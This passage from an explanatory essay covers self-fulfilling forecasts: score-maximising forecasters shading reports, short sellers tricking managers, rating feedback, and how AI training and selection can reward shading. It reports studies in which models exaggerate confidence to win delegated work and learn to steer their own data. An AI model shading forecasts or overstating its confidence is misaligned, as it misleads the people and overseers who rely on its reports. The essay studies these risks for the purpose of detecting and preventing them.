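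Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large the errors typically are. For yes-or-no questions with straight-line responses and slopes up to 0.5, some position of the fixed point produced a gap as large as the limit. At higher slopes the largest gap shrank, as in the second table.

They then generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them, abandoning each of the rest after two minutes. They measured error by squaring the gap for each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The average error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the worlds had an error above 0.138. A forecaster who overstated one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understated another's by seven would have an error of about 0.1.

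The random worlds respond strongly to what the forecaster reports, so those figures are not estimates for real forecasters. The published averages imply a typical strength of about 0.56 on a measure comparable to the influence slope. The position of the fixed point predicted the error better than the strength of the response did (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.31). Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. To judge the risk of shading, a decision maker therefore needs a rough idea of the honest forecast as well as the slope.

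### A bank with three honest forecasts

In the earlier bank-run example, the newspaper's forecast has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The probability of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the AI must be honest, its expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. An AI minimizing this loss would avoid the middle forecast and have no preference between the other two, although 10% means a fairly safe bank and 90% a probable collapse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point lying between two others never has the best score of the three, whichever strictly proper score the newspaper uses. Honest forecasters with a choice of fixed points will therefore tend to choose the more extreme ones.

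If the newspaper's AI were free to report anything, it would report a 100% chance of a run rather than any of the three. That report would make the actual chance of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. Its best low report, about 3%, would make the chance of a run 8%, but the expected loss would be higher, at 0.078.

The AI favors a run because a run is easier to make predictable than no run, not out of hostility to the bank. In this formula, a forecast can push the chance of a run to within 5.4 percentage points of 100% but only to within 8.1 points of 0%. The logarithmic score also favors a run, with a report of about 97%.

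### A hospital with no honest forecast

Thresholds create a different difficulty, because there may be no honest forecast to depart from. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is then too high, and any forecast of 70% or less is too low. The Brier score still ranks the dishonest reports:

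| Report | Extra care? | Patients who die | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The report that scores best is exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care. With that report, 90 out of every 100 such patients die. Reporting 90%, the correct risk without extra care, would save 70 of them but get the worst score in the table.

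The same incentive can also lead to a good outcome. In the earlier emergency-team example, the best-scoring report is just under 60%, so the company sends the team and the launch's chance of success doubles. The forecaster is indifferent to the outcome in both cases, and the best-scoring report happens to help the launch but not the patients.

A forecast that leads to a bad outcome can score only slightly better than one that prevents it. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified version of their pandemic example in which the government imposes distancing if the forecast is above 50%, and infections surge if and only if the government doesn't impose it. A report of 50% has the lowest Brier loss, 0.25, but makes a surge certain. A report of 51% would prevent the surge, with a loss of 0.26.

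### When a forecaster would not shade

These calculations assume a forecaster that knows its influence and chooses its report to maximise its expected score. It doesn't need to know its influence exactly, because the expected score for a yes-or-no event depends only on the average true probability. Suppose the AI thinks the slope is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, with the fixed point at 60% in both cases. Its best report is 67.5%, the same as if it knew the slope was 0.3.

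Finding the best report by trial and error is much harder. At a slope of 0.3, shading improves the expected loss by only 0.00225, while the loss on each launch varies far more by chance. A forecaster that tried 60% on some launches and 67.5% on others would need about 60,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a slope of 0.5, where the best report is 100%, it would need only about 830 of each. So where influence is modest, shading is mainly a concern with forecasters that can deduce their influence or that learn from an enormous number of cases.

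The type of question matters too. A change in the chance of a yes-or-no event nearly always changes how uncertain the event is, but the average of a quantity such as inflation can move while the spread around it stays the same. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) studies a forecaster who predicts a single number, is penalized by the square of the error, and knows that a decision maker will respond. If the forecaster can foresee the response exactly, the best forecast is unbiased.

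Suppose inflation is heading for 4%, the central bank's target is 2%, and the bank always lowers inflation by half the gap between the forecast and the target. A forecast of 3.33% then leads to inflation of 3.33% on average. No other forecast has a lower expected loss, because the bank's response moves inflation without making it easier or harder to predict.

Now suppose the forecaster thinks the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to remove the whole gap. On average the response is the same, so 3.33% is still unbiased. But the forecast now affects the spread of possible results. After a forecast of 3.33%, inflation will be either 4% or 2.67%. After a forecast of 3.2%, it will be either 4% or 2.8%, which are closer together. The best forecast is 3.2%, although inflation will then average 3.4%. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that some bias remains even if the bank anticipates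 it and adjusts, and that the bias disappears as the bank's response becomes predictable.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu connect this to the inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff, which the Fed's policymakers use when they set interest rates. Those forecasts have been too high or too low for years at a time. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, inflation tended to be about one point higher when the forecast was one point higher. By the middle of the 2000s, inflation tended to be lower when the forecast was higher. Economists usually attribute such patterns to irrational forecasters, or to forecasters who consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other. The model offers another explanation, though Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim it is the only one. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so they may not be trying to predict the Fed's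 response.

The most important assumption is that the forecaster accounts for its own influence when maximising its score. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a forecaster that doesn't. It treats the true probability as given and adjusts its report to match. The new report changes its belief, so it adjusts the report again. In the launch example, a first report of 50% would make the true chance 57%. A report of 57% would make it 59.1%, a report of 59.1% would make it 59.7%, and the reports would settle at the honest 60%. This forecaster has no incentive to make the launch more predictable, because it never compares how the launch would go under different reports.

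Whether training produces a forecaster of this kind or a score-maximiser is a separate question, and an honest forecaster can still do harm. If the newspaper's AI adjusted its reports in this way, a starting guess of 55% would drift down to 10%, while one of 65% would climb to 90%, so the depositors' fate would depend on the AI's starting guess. In the hospital, the reports would keep alternating between 90% and 20%, because a report of 90% would bring the extra care and lower the risk to 20%, and a report of 20% would take the care away and raise the risk to 90%.

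## How traders gain by misleading firms that read share prices

A trader who has bet against the company's shares has a stake in whether its launch goes ahead, unlike an AI that shades its forecast to improve its accuracy score. The trader can influence that decision if managers watch the share price. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) showed that such a trader can profit without knowing anything about the company's prospects. The trader sells shares, the managers take the falling price as bad news, and they cancel a project that was worth doing.

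The trader does this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying the same number to give back to the lender. If the price has fallen in the meantime, the short seller keeps the difference.

### How a short seller gets a sound launch cancelled

The following example simplifies Goldstein and Guembel's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose the launch would add $36 to the value of each share if demand is strong and subtract $12 if demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, so the launch is worth $12 a share on average, and the managers will go ahead unless they learn something discouraging. The prices below leave out the value of the rest of the company, which would add the same amount to each price.

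A speculator has a 75% chance of finding out beforehand whether demand will be strong, and nobody else knows whether the speculator has succeeded. One other trader buys a share, sells a share or does nothing, with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the launch. A dealer sees only the sum of the two traders' orders and sets the price at a share's expected value given that sum. There are two rounds of trading, and the speculator can buy or sell one share in each. The managers then look at the trading and make their decision.

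A speculator with good news buys, and one with bad news sells. But a speculator who has found out nothing also does best by selling in both rounds. The profit depends on what the other trader does:

| Other trader | Probability | Launch | Speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy in the first round | 6/9 | Cancelled | $0 |
| Buys in the first round only | 2/9 | Cancelled | $13 |
| Buys in both rounds | 1/9 | Goes ahead | $1 on average |

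If the other trader doesn't buy in the first round, everyone can tell the speculator sold. They can't tell whether the speculator had bad news or no news, but the launch is worth an average of −$2.40 a share across the two possibilities, so the managers will cancel it. The price drops to zero before the speculator can profit.

If the other trader buys, the two orders cancel out and the price is $13. The speculator then sells a second share. If the other trader doesn't buy this time, the managers cancel the launch, the price falls to zero, and the speculator pays nothing to buy back a share that sold for $13. If the other trader does buy again, the managers have learned nothing and go ahead with the launch, and the speculator has sold a share worth $12 on average for $13. Over all the cases, the speculator makes $3.

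Of this $3 profit, $0.33 comes from selling at too high a price. The dealer sets the price at $13 because the speculator probably has information that will help the managers decide well. The speculator knows there is none this time, so the shares are worth at most $12 on average. The other $2.67 comes from the cancellation, which destroys a launch worth $12 a share after the speculator has sold at $13.

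If trading didn't affect what the company does, an uninformed trader would lose money by selling first. The sale would push the price down, but the shares would still be worth as much on average as before when the trader had to buy them back. The scheme also needs two rounds of trading, because with only one, the trader's selling price would already reflect the cancellation.

### When the scheme works, and why buying doesn't

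Goldstein and Guembel find that manipulation requires managers who are ready to cancel when they see selling. This is more likely when the project isn't worth much on average, when its result is very uncertain, and when the market is likely to know something the managers don't. Write *a* for the project's average value and *d* for how far the good and bad results lie from that average. The model has an equilibrium with manipulation whenever the chance that the speculator is informed is above

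2*a*/(*a* + *d*).

In the example, *a* is $12 and *d* is $24, so the chance must be above 67%, and it is 75%. If the launch were worth $18 on average with the same spread, the chance would have to be above 86%.

The speculator can therefore bluff only because such speculators are usually informed. Goldstein and Guembel find that traders who never have information lose money by copying the scheme, because they sometimes sell while an informed speculator is buying. An AI forecaster with a good record would be in the speculator's position, since managers would act on its pessimistic forecasts even when it had little evidence for them.

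A speculator with no information can't profit in the same way by buying shares. Suppose the launch would lose money on average, so the managers will cancel it unless the share price rises. The speculator could buy shares, push up the price and get the product launched, but would then own shares in a company that had made a bad investment. The speculator would also have overpaid for them, because the dealer sets the price on the assumption that trading will help the managers decide well. A mistaken launch and a mistaken cancellation both lower the value of the shares, so only someone who has bet against the shares gains from causing either.

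This argument assumes that the speculator starts with no shares and no other stake. The product manager in the earlier example wanted a bigger budget and so had a reason to raise the forecast. A supplier who expected orders from the launch would also have a reason to raise it.

### Why bad news reaches the price slowly

When a short seller does have bad news, managers may respond to the falling share price by fixing the company. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, show that such responses make selling on bad news less profitable and buying on good news more profitable.

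Suppose a company is worth $100 a share in good conditions and $60 in bad ones if the managers change nothing. Cutting investment would make it worth $90 in good conditions and $70 in bad ones. A short seller knows that conditions are bad. The dealer, after seeing some selling, thinks there is a two-thirds chance that they are bad. If the managers do nothing, the dealer sets the price at $73.33, and the short seller makes $13.33 a share once the conditions become known. If the managers respond to the selling by cutting investment, the price is $76.67, and the short seller makes only $6.67.

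The short seller's profit shrinks because the cut reduces the difference in the firm's value between good and bad conditions, and knowing which conditions hold is the short seller's only advantage. The dealer expects the cut and allows for it in the price, so the smaller profit isn't due to surprise. If trading is costly enough, the short seller won't trade. The managers then don't get bad news they would have welcomed, and some bad projects go ahead.

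Short sellers lost money in this way when Coca-Cola abandoned its purchase of Quaker Oats, described earlier, and Coca-Cola's shares rebounded. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell 19% in September 2001 when it announced that it would buy Compaq, another computer maker. They rose 17% when Walter Hewlett, a director and the son of a founder, came out against the deal. These cases show why a short seller might hold back, but not how often short sellers do, because nobody can observe the trades they decide not to make.

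The two models imply that traders without information sell too much and traders with bad news sell too little. In both, the short seller does better when the managers make mistakes. Traders with bad news are no longer reluctant to sell if the news makes the company worse, for example by driving away its lenders, because they then gain from the damage.

### Credit ratings that make themselves correct

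A credit rating agency, which grades how likely borrowers are to default, is the closest human parallel to an AI forecaster. It publishes an estimate, people act on it, and its reputation depends on accuracy. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, Manso (2011) studies an agency that aims only to be accurate and finds that this goal may not determine which rating it should give.

In the model, lenders charge a company more interest when its rating is lower. The higher payments lead the owners to default sooner, which makes the low rating correct. A high rating also proves correct, because lower payments let the company last longer. Such arrangements were common. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms said they had contracts with terms that depended on their rating.

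The accurate ratings are fixed points, like the three honest forecasts in the bank-run example, and the choice between them can be expensive. Manso calculated one case in which bankruptcy destroys a fifth of a company's assets. The expected cost of bankruptcy was about 10% of the value of the company's assets under the harshest accurate ratings and close to zero under the most lenient.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it typically ignored contract terms that a downgrade would trigger: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But two otherwise identical companies with different terms may default at different times, so ignoring the terms makes the ratings inaccurate. Moody's began to test whether companies could survive if a downgrade triggered the terms. Manso points out that failing this test doesn't justify a downgrade,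 because the company may be safe as long as its rating stays high.

Manso proposes that the company pay the agency a small fee for as long as the company survives. If the fee is small enough, the agency still puts accuracy first, but when more than one rating would prove accurate, it has a reason to choose the one that keeps the company alive. A large fee would tempt the agency to inflate its clients' ratings. Manso cites He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities.

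An accuracy score wouldn't replace this fee, because it favours whichever honest forecast is more extreme. For example, a company might have a 5% chance of default if the AI forecast 5%, but go bankrupt at once if the AI forecast 100%. Either forecast would be accurate, but 100% would score better, so an honest AI that chose by score would bankrupt the company. Giving the AI a small preference for the company's survival could reverse the choice, but somebody would have to decide which outcomes the AI should prefer and keep that preference from outweighing accuracy.

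A second rating agency may help or hurt, depending on how contracts combine the two ratings. In Manso's model, if the interest rate depends on the lower rating, only the harshest accurate ratings remain possible, and if it depends on the higher one, only the most lenient do. Both kinds of contract are common.

Readers may also follow a rating without believing it. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, ran experiments in which people chose whether to invest in firms, with and without a rating agency. The ratings strongly affected their choices, mainly by changing what they expected other investors to do. Likewise, a bank might think an AI's pessimistic forecast is wrong but still refuse to lend, because it expects other lenders to pull out.

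### Changing the outcome directly

Goldstein and Guembel's speculator can affect the launch only through the managers, who could stop the scheme by ignoring the share price. Ignoring the price would not stop a trader who can change the outcome directly. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) analyse a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. The bets give employees a reason to work harder on the project or to obstruct it, depending on which outcome they backed.

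Some of this effort cancels out, but usually not all of it. In a version with two equally cautious traders, their combined efforts push towards success when the market's estimate of the chance of success is below 50%, and towards failure when it is above 50%. The trader who thinks the chance is closer to 50% gains more from the same effort, and so tries harder.

A real case occurred on public prediction markets in October 2025, when people were betting on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, would use on its quarterly earnings call. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the betting market was worth $84,000. Although it was a stunt, it showed how easily one person could decide the result.

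In a more serious case, on 15 April 2026, the temperature reading at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above those elsewhere in the city, and an anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket won $21,398 by betting on a high of 22°C. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that France's weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint alleging tampering. If someone did tamper with the sensor, they changed the record without changing the weather, so an influence slope of zero for the weather itself would not have protected against it.

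The most systematic evidence comes from bets on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that traders who hold these bets buy or sell Bitcoin in the final seconds to push its price past the level that decides the winner, and that the price returns within ten seconds. In rounds that were still close enough for this to work, a side with a market price above 90% lost about a third of the time, compared with one time in a hundred in other rounds. Longer betting periods, limits on the size of bets, and settling on an average price would make this manipulation less profitable.

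An AI agent that also runs the advertising can make its own forecast come true, whereas an AI that only reports a probability can change the launch only by influencing the people who read its forecast.

### How often traders mislead firms

There is good evidence that traders manipulate outcomes and settlement prices, but much less evidence that they trick managers into cancelling sound projects. Goldstein and Guembel cite Desai and colleagues (2002), who found that heavily shorted companies were more likely to be delisted for reasons other than a merger. Manipulation could explain this, but so could short sellers correctly identifying failing companies.

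Changes in the rules on short selling give a somewhat better test. *Short-Sale Constraints and Corporate Investment* describes work by Grullon, Michenaud and Weston (2015), who found that investment fell after an American reform relaxed some limits on short selling, but only at smaller companies. Researchers have since questioned inferences of this kind. Even if short selling caused the fall, the companies may have cancelled bad projects, or had more trouble raising money, without anyone misleading them.

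Researchers also look for prices that fall and then recover. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) studied campaigns in which short sellers publicly attack a company, and found that in 12% of them the share price fell and then returned to its earlier level. From this they roughly estimated that 2.3% to 5.4% of campaigns show worrying signs of manipulation. But this test is unsuited to catching Goldstein and Guembel's speculator. When that scheme succeeds, the company loses the project, so there is no reason to expect the price to recover, and the manipulation looks like a correct warning.

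Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and found them relatively efficient even though some traders may have had ulterior motives. But suspicion of manipulation can do harm by itself. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of market prices, and chose worse policies even when there was no manipulation.

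### Limiting and disclosing stakes

Goldstein and Guembel suggest making short selling moderately expensive, because the scheme depends on it. In the launch example, a speculator with no information expects to make $3 by selling, while one with bad news expects about $8.33. A cost of $5 would therefore deter only the uninformed speculator. Goldstein and Guembel caution that traders would also change their strategies in other ways. *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment* presents a later model in which moderate costs also remove the incentive to manipulate, but higher costs make prices less informative and reduce investment.

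Disclosure instead helps readers judge how far to trust a trader. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, study markets in which a participant has an interest in the decision the forecast will guide. Readers who know about that interest can discount the participant's trades, but if they only suspect it, they may distrust the whole market.

Both safeguards could be adapted to the people behind an AI forecaster. The company could forbid the AI's developer and operator from betting against its shares, and require them to disclose any business with its rivals. If the AI can trade or hold money, the same rules should cover its accounts. These rules would not reveal or remove a preference that the AI acquired in training, since it wouldn't appear in any list of holdings.

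The company also cannot assume that an AI would lean towards cancellation, as a short seller does. An operator who earned a commission on every approved launch would gain from forecasts that were too high. But whatever the AI's motive, a mistake is harder to discover when it stops a launch than when it leads to one.

Suppose the company launches every product with a forecast of 60% or more. If the AI reports 65% for 100 products when its actual estimate is 50%, all of them launch, about 50 succeed, and the company can see that the forecasts were too high. If it reports 50% for 100 products when its actual estimate is 65%, none launch. The AI incurs no Brier loss on those forecasts, and its record on the products that did launch may still be perfect.

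Dow, Goldstein and Guembel (2017), in *Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment*, make the same point about companies. If a firm turns down an opportunity, nobody may ever find out whether it was valuable. They also show that traders research projects less when the projects are unlikely to go ahead, because the share price won't depend on what they learn. But information is most useful when a project is close to breaking even, because it can then help the managers make the right decision.

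An AI trained on the company's past launches would have a similar gap in its data. If it was too pessimistic about some type of product, the company would stop launching that type, and later training data would contain no successes to correct it.

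## Checking whether an AI forecaster has a reason to shade

Any reason an AI forecaster has to shade its predictions comes from how its developer trained it, chose it over other versions and set it up to produce reports. It usually has no account to inspect, whereas a short seller's brokerage account shows what the trader would gain if the company cancelled its launch. But the developer can keep records of the training, selection and setup, and a company can ask to see them before it relies on the forecasts.

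### Training on questions that resolved long ago

The simplest way to train a forecaster is on past events. The developer gives the model the information that was available on some earlier date, asks for a probability, and scores the answer against what happened. Like McCarthy's weatherman, the model can't change the outcome by what it reports, so a proper score rewards it for honesty and not for shading.

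An earlier version of the forecaster may have affected some of those outcomes, though. Suppose the company has used the AI for three years and adds last year's launches to the training data. Some of them succeeded partly because the old version gave them high forecasts. The new version can't change those outcomes, so it has nothing to gain from exaggerating, but the success rates it learns depend on what the old version reported. If the company keeps retraining this way, the reports tend to move towards a fixed point, for the same reason as they did with the forecaster discussed above that treated the true probability as given.

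For each training question, the developer's records should show when it resolved and whether anyone had acted on a forecast about it before then, including a forecast from an older version of the forecaster. A developer who kept only the outcomes can't rule out that the forecasts helped cause them.

### Learning from outcomes the forecasts affected

A developer may instead keep updating the model as live results come in. Whether this rewards shading depends on how the update works. Take the launch whose true chance of success is 42% plus 0.3 times the report, so that the honest forecast is 60% and the best-scoring one is 67.5%. The table gives the expected Brier loss of four reports, calculated in two ways:

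| Report | Loss on launches that succeed 60% of the time | Loss on the launches that follow this report |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2425 | 0.2440 |
| 60% | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 65% | 0.2425 | 0.2380 |
| 67.5% | 0.2456 | 0.2378 |

In the middle column, the success rate stays fixed at the level that follows an honest report. In the right-hand column, it changes with the report. Training favours a report of 60% if it compares reports as in the middle column, and 67.5% if it compares them as in the right-hand column.

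Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, makes the comparison in the middle column. After each launch, it calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on the same result. At a report of 60%, a success pushes the report up with a force of 0.8, and a failure pushes it down with a force of 1.2. Successes happen 60% of the time, so the upward and downward pushes both average 0.48, and the report stays at 60%. This is true even though the forecast helped cause some of the successes, because the calculation takes each result as given.

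Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. For the Brier score, the average push is zero only at a fixed point. A forecaster that starts close enough to a fixed point and takes small enough steps will settle there if the influence slope at that point is between −1 and 1. In the earlier bank-run example, the reports drifted away from 60% and towards 10% or 90% because the slope is 1.225 at 60%, but only 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%.

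Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, make the comparison in the right-hand column. The model tries different reports, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Suppose it reports 55% on half of these launches and 65% on the other half. The high reports lose less on average because the launches that follow them are more predictable, so training pushes the model towards high reports. If the forecast had not affected the launches, both reports would have lost 0.2425 on average and training would have favoured neither. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same result by learning to estimate the score of every possible report and then choosing the report with the highest estimate.

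The distinction matters for language models because developers often use reinforcement learning to train them to reason in writing before they give a number. This method rewards shading on questions where people acted on the model's forecasts, though only slightly when the slope is modest, and does not reward it on old questions.

A similar choice arises when a developer judges a forecaster by its regret, meaning how much better some other forecaster would have done. An honest forecaster who reported 60% has no regret if the alternative is scored on the same launches, since a report of 67.5% would have lost 0.2456 on them. If the alternative also gets credit for the launches it would have helped, it loses only 0.2378, and the honest forecaster looks worse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when regret is measured on the same outcomes, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero over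 time if and only if its average error does, as long as its scores stay within reasonable limits.

The useful question for the developer is whether training ever compared reports by scoring them against different outcomes, each partly caused by the report itself. The training code would show this. The developer should also have a list of the questions on which the model was rewarded after someone had seen its forecast.

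### Choosing between versions by live accuracy

Even if each version of a model learned only from old questions, the developer can restore the incentive to shade by releasing whichever version has the best live record. Suppose one version reports 60% for the launches in the table and another, for whatever reason, shades its report to 67.5%. After each has forecast 1,000 launches, the second version will have the better average score about 64% of the time. If the slope were 0.5, where the best report is 100%, a version that reported 100% would be ahead about 83% of the time after 100 launches each. Releasing the version with the better score therefore favors shading even if the developer can't reliably detect the difference, and repeated selection adds to the effect.

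Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this kind of selection with very small models in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But whenever the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number was certain to be zero in the next round. The model could therefore score worse now to make a later prediction easier.

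Models trained by ordinary gradient descent kept their predictions near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to predict above 0.5, although they were still scored on prediction error and only the way of choosing models had changed.

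A second test used a game in which an agent gained half a point by defecting but lost a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues expected the agents to defect because they were set up to consider only the current round. Under population-based training, many learned to cooperate. So did some agents trained without it, using Q-learning, which estimates from experience how many points each action earns. In three of five runs, these Q-learning agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tended to coincide with high scores. As a result, the agents' estimates for the current action included the benefit of the previous one.

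Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommended articles and tried to predict what readers would click. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak forecasters couldn't exploit their influence.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each model to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another model would benefit from any change it made. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small tests, but it didn't work in the news simulation. All of these environments were artificial, built so that the models could change their own data. The experiments are good evidence that a selection method can create an incentive that you couldn't see from the score alone,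 but they don't show how strong that incentive would be in a modern forecaster.

To check for this, a company needs to know which results the developer used to decide what to release, and how many versions it chose from. The company should also check its own records, because if it tries three vendors' forecasters on real launches and keeps the one with the best score, it is selecting on live accuracy too, and none of the vendors' training records would show that.

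### Searching over possible reports

Some forecasting software generates several candidate reports before it releases one. If the software predicts how managers would respond to each and picks the one with the best expected score, it will report 67.5% for the launch in the table. It can do this without having learned from any launch it influenced.

A search doesn't have to reward shading. The software could look for a report that will still be accurate after the managers have read it, which would lead it to report 60%. Both searches require a model of how people respond to forecasts, so evidence that the system considers its own influence isn't evidence that it shades. Whether it shades depends on how it uses that model to choose a report, and the code and logs should show the candidates and the rule for choosing between them.

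A neural network might also carry out such a search internally, where no log records it. If the model reasons in writing, that text may help reveal the search. An honest forecaster can be expected to discuss how the managers would react to a forecast of 70%, but it is a warning sign if the text discusses which forecast would score best after they reacted. The absence of such a passage is only weak evidence that no search took place, because the written reasoning may leave out part of what determined the answer.

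### Goals from other training

An AI forecaster may shade its predictions for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Many language models are trained partly by rewarding answers people like, and researchers have found that this can make models flatter or manipulate their users. A model with such a habit might give enthusiastic managers a forecast of 65% when its own estimate is 55%. The Brier score would penalise this, but a habit from earlier training could outweigh the penalty, as the product manager's interest in the budget did.

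The developer can list every stage of training and what each stage rewarded. The list would show where an unwanted goal could have come from, but not whether the model had learned one. To find that out, researchers have to give the model something to gain and watch what it reports.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) checks whether an AI agent has a reason to shade its reports, using a game about delegating work. A user can do a task herself or pay the agent a fee to do it. The agent keeps the fee whether it succeeds or fails. It knows whether it will probably succeed and reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how capable or honest the agent is, and she sees how it performs only on the tasks she delegates.

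Arghal and colleagues prove that consistently honest reporting isn't an equilibrium when the game lasts two rounds, if they exclude final rounds that leave both players worse off than they need to be. The reason is that a user who believed every report would blame bad luck for a failure after a high-confidence report, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

They then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true chance of success on each task, so that a false report couldn't be a misjudgement. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and how much weight the agent should give to the current fee, across 100 situations. On average, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In the situations where the theory predicts that the agent will always exaggerate, the model did so about 72% of the time. The model seems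 to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The model also exaggerated when estimating its own chance of answering real multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence was already about 10 points above its accuracy outside the game, and the gap doubled to 19 points inside it. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the model was 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it.

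Arghal and colleagues calculated from the model's behaviour in the 100 situations that a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by working with an honest agent instead of doing every task herself. A user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated would still lose about 48% of that gain, because a report of high confidence would no longer distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

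The game also gives the agent a motive to avoid being tested. When it reports low confidence, the user does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. A launch forecaster has the same opportunity, since a pessimistic report can stop the launch and leave no outcome to score. In theory, an agent may report low confidence even on tasks it would probably complete, but only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority. The model almost never did this in the experiment, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete.

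The experiment shows that a model can shade its reports when its role gives it a stake. It doesn't show that models acquire such motives in training, because the fee was part of the game. A company should therefore ask for the instructions the forecaster receives in use, as well as its training history. A vendor's instructions might, for example, mention a commission on approved launches.

None of this is evidence that a deployed forecaster has shaded its reports to make them come true. Krueger and colleagues used simulations, and Arghal and colleagues used a game in which the report affected whether the agent got the work, not whether the agent would succeed at it.

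### Whether careful training is enough

Researchers argued about self-fulfilling forecasts long before language models became good forecasters. They used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions, and many hoped an oracle would be safer than an AI that acts. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke warned in 2017 that an oracle's answers could still influence the events it was predicting. In 2019 Abram Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine and the people who worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

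One view is that careful credit assignment solves the problem. Credit assignment means deciding which results count for or against a model during training. If the developer trains only on forecasts that nobody saw before the question resolved, a self-fulfilling forecast can never earn a reward. In Armstrong's proposal, the developer hides a small, randomly chosen share of the forecasts and updates the model on those alone.

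Hiding a forecast is hard because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, people who want an answer may ask the same question again in different words. If the company hides the forecast for a launch but acts on the AI's forecast of first-year sales, what the AI reported still affects the launch result. A developer would have to hide every closely related forecast too, which takes a lot of work and deprives the company of the forecasts it wanted.

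The other group accepts that careful training can remove the reward but doubts that this determines how the model will behave in use. A model that has never seen its own forecasts affect an outcome might ignore its influence, or might infer that it has some and use it to improve its score. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a forecaster that ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing them, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

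They are somewhat more hopeful about myopia, where the forecaster considers each prediction in isolation, and think many training methods may produce it. The models in Krueger and colleagues' tests accepted a worse score now to make a later prediction easier, which a myopic forecaster wouldn't do. It could still report 67.5% for the launch, because that improves its score on that same prediction.

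A question can also have several correct answers, as in the bank-run example, and training on old questions gives the model no reason to prefer one of them. A capable model could discover such self-confirming answers from its general knowledge, even if none appeared in its training. Which one it gave might then depend on an accident of training or a goal the model had picked up elsewhere. In the most dramatic versions of this worry, the AI's answer causes a catastrophe that makes the answer correct. Some sceptics find these scenarios far-fetched and are more concerned about AI agents.

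Careful credit assignment is still worth having, because without it training may teach the model to shade. A model trained with it would shade only if it treated a good score as a goal in itself and kept pursuing that goal after training, when nobody is rewarding it. That is possible, but it is a much more specific suspicion, and training records can't confirm it or rule it out.

### LawZero's case for a disinterested predictor

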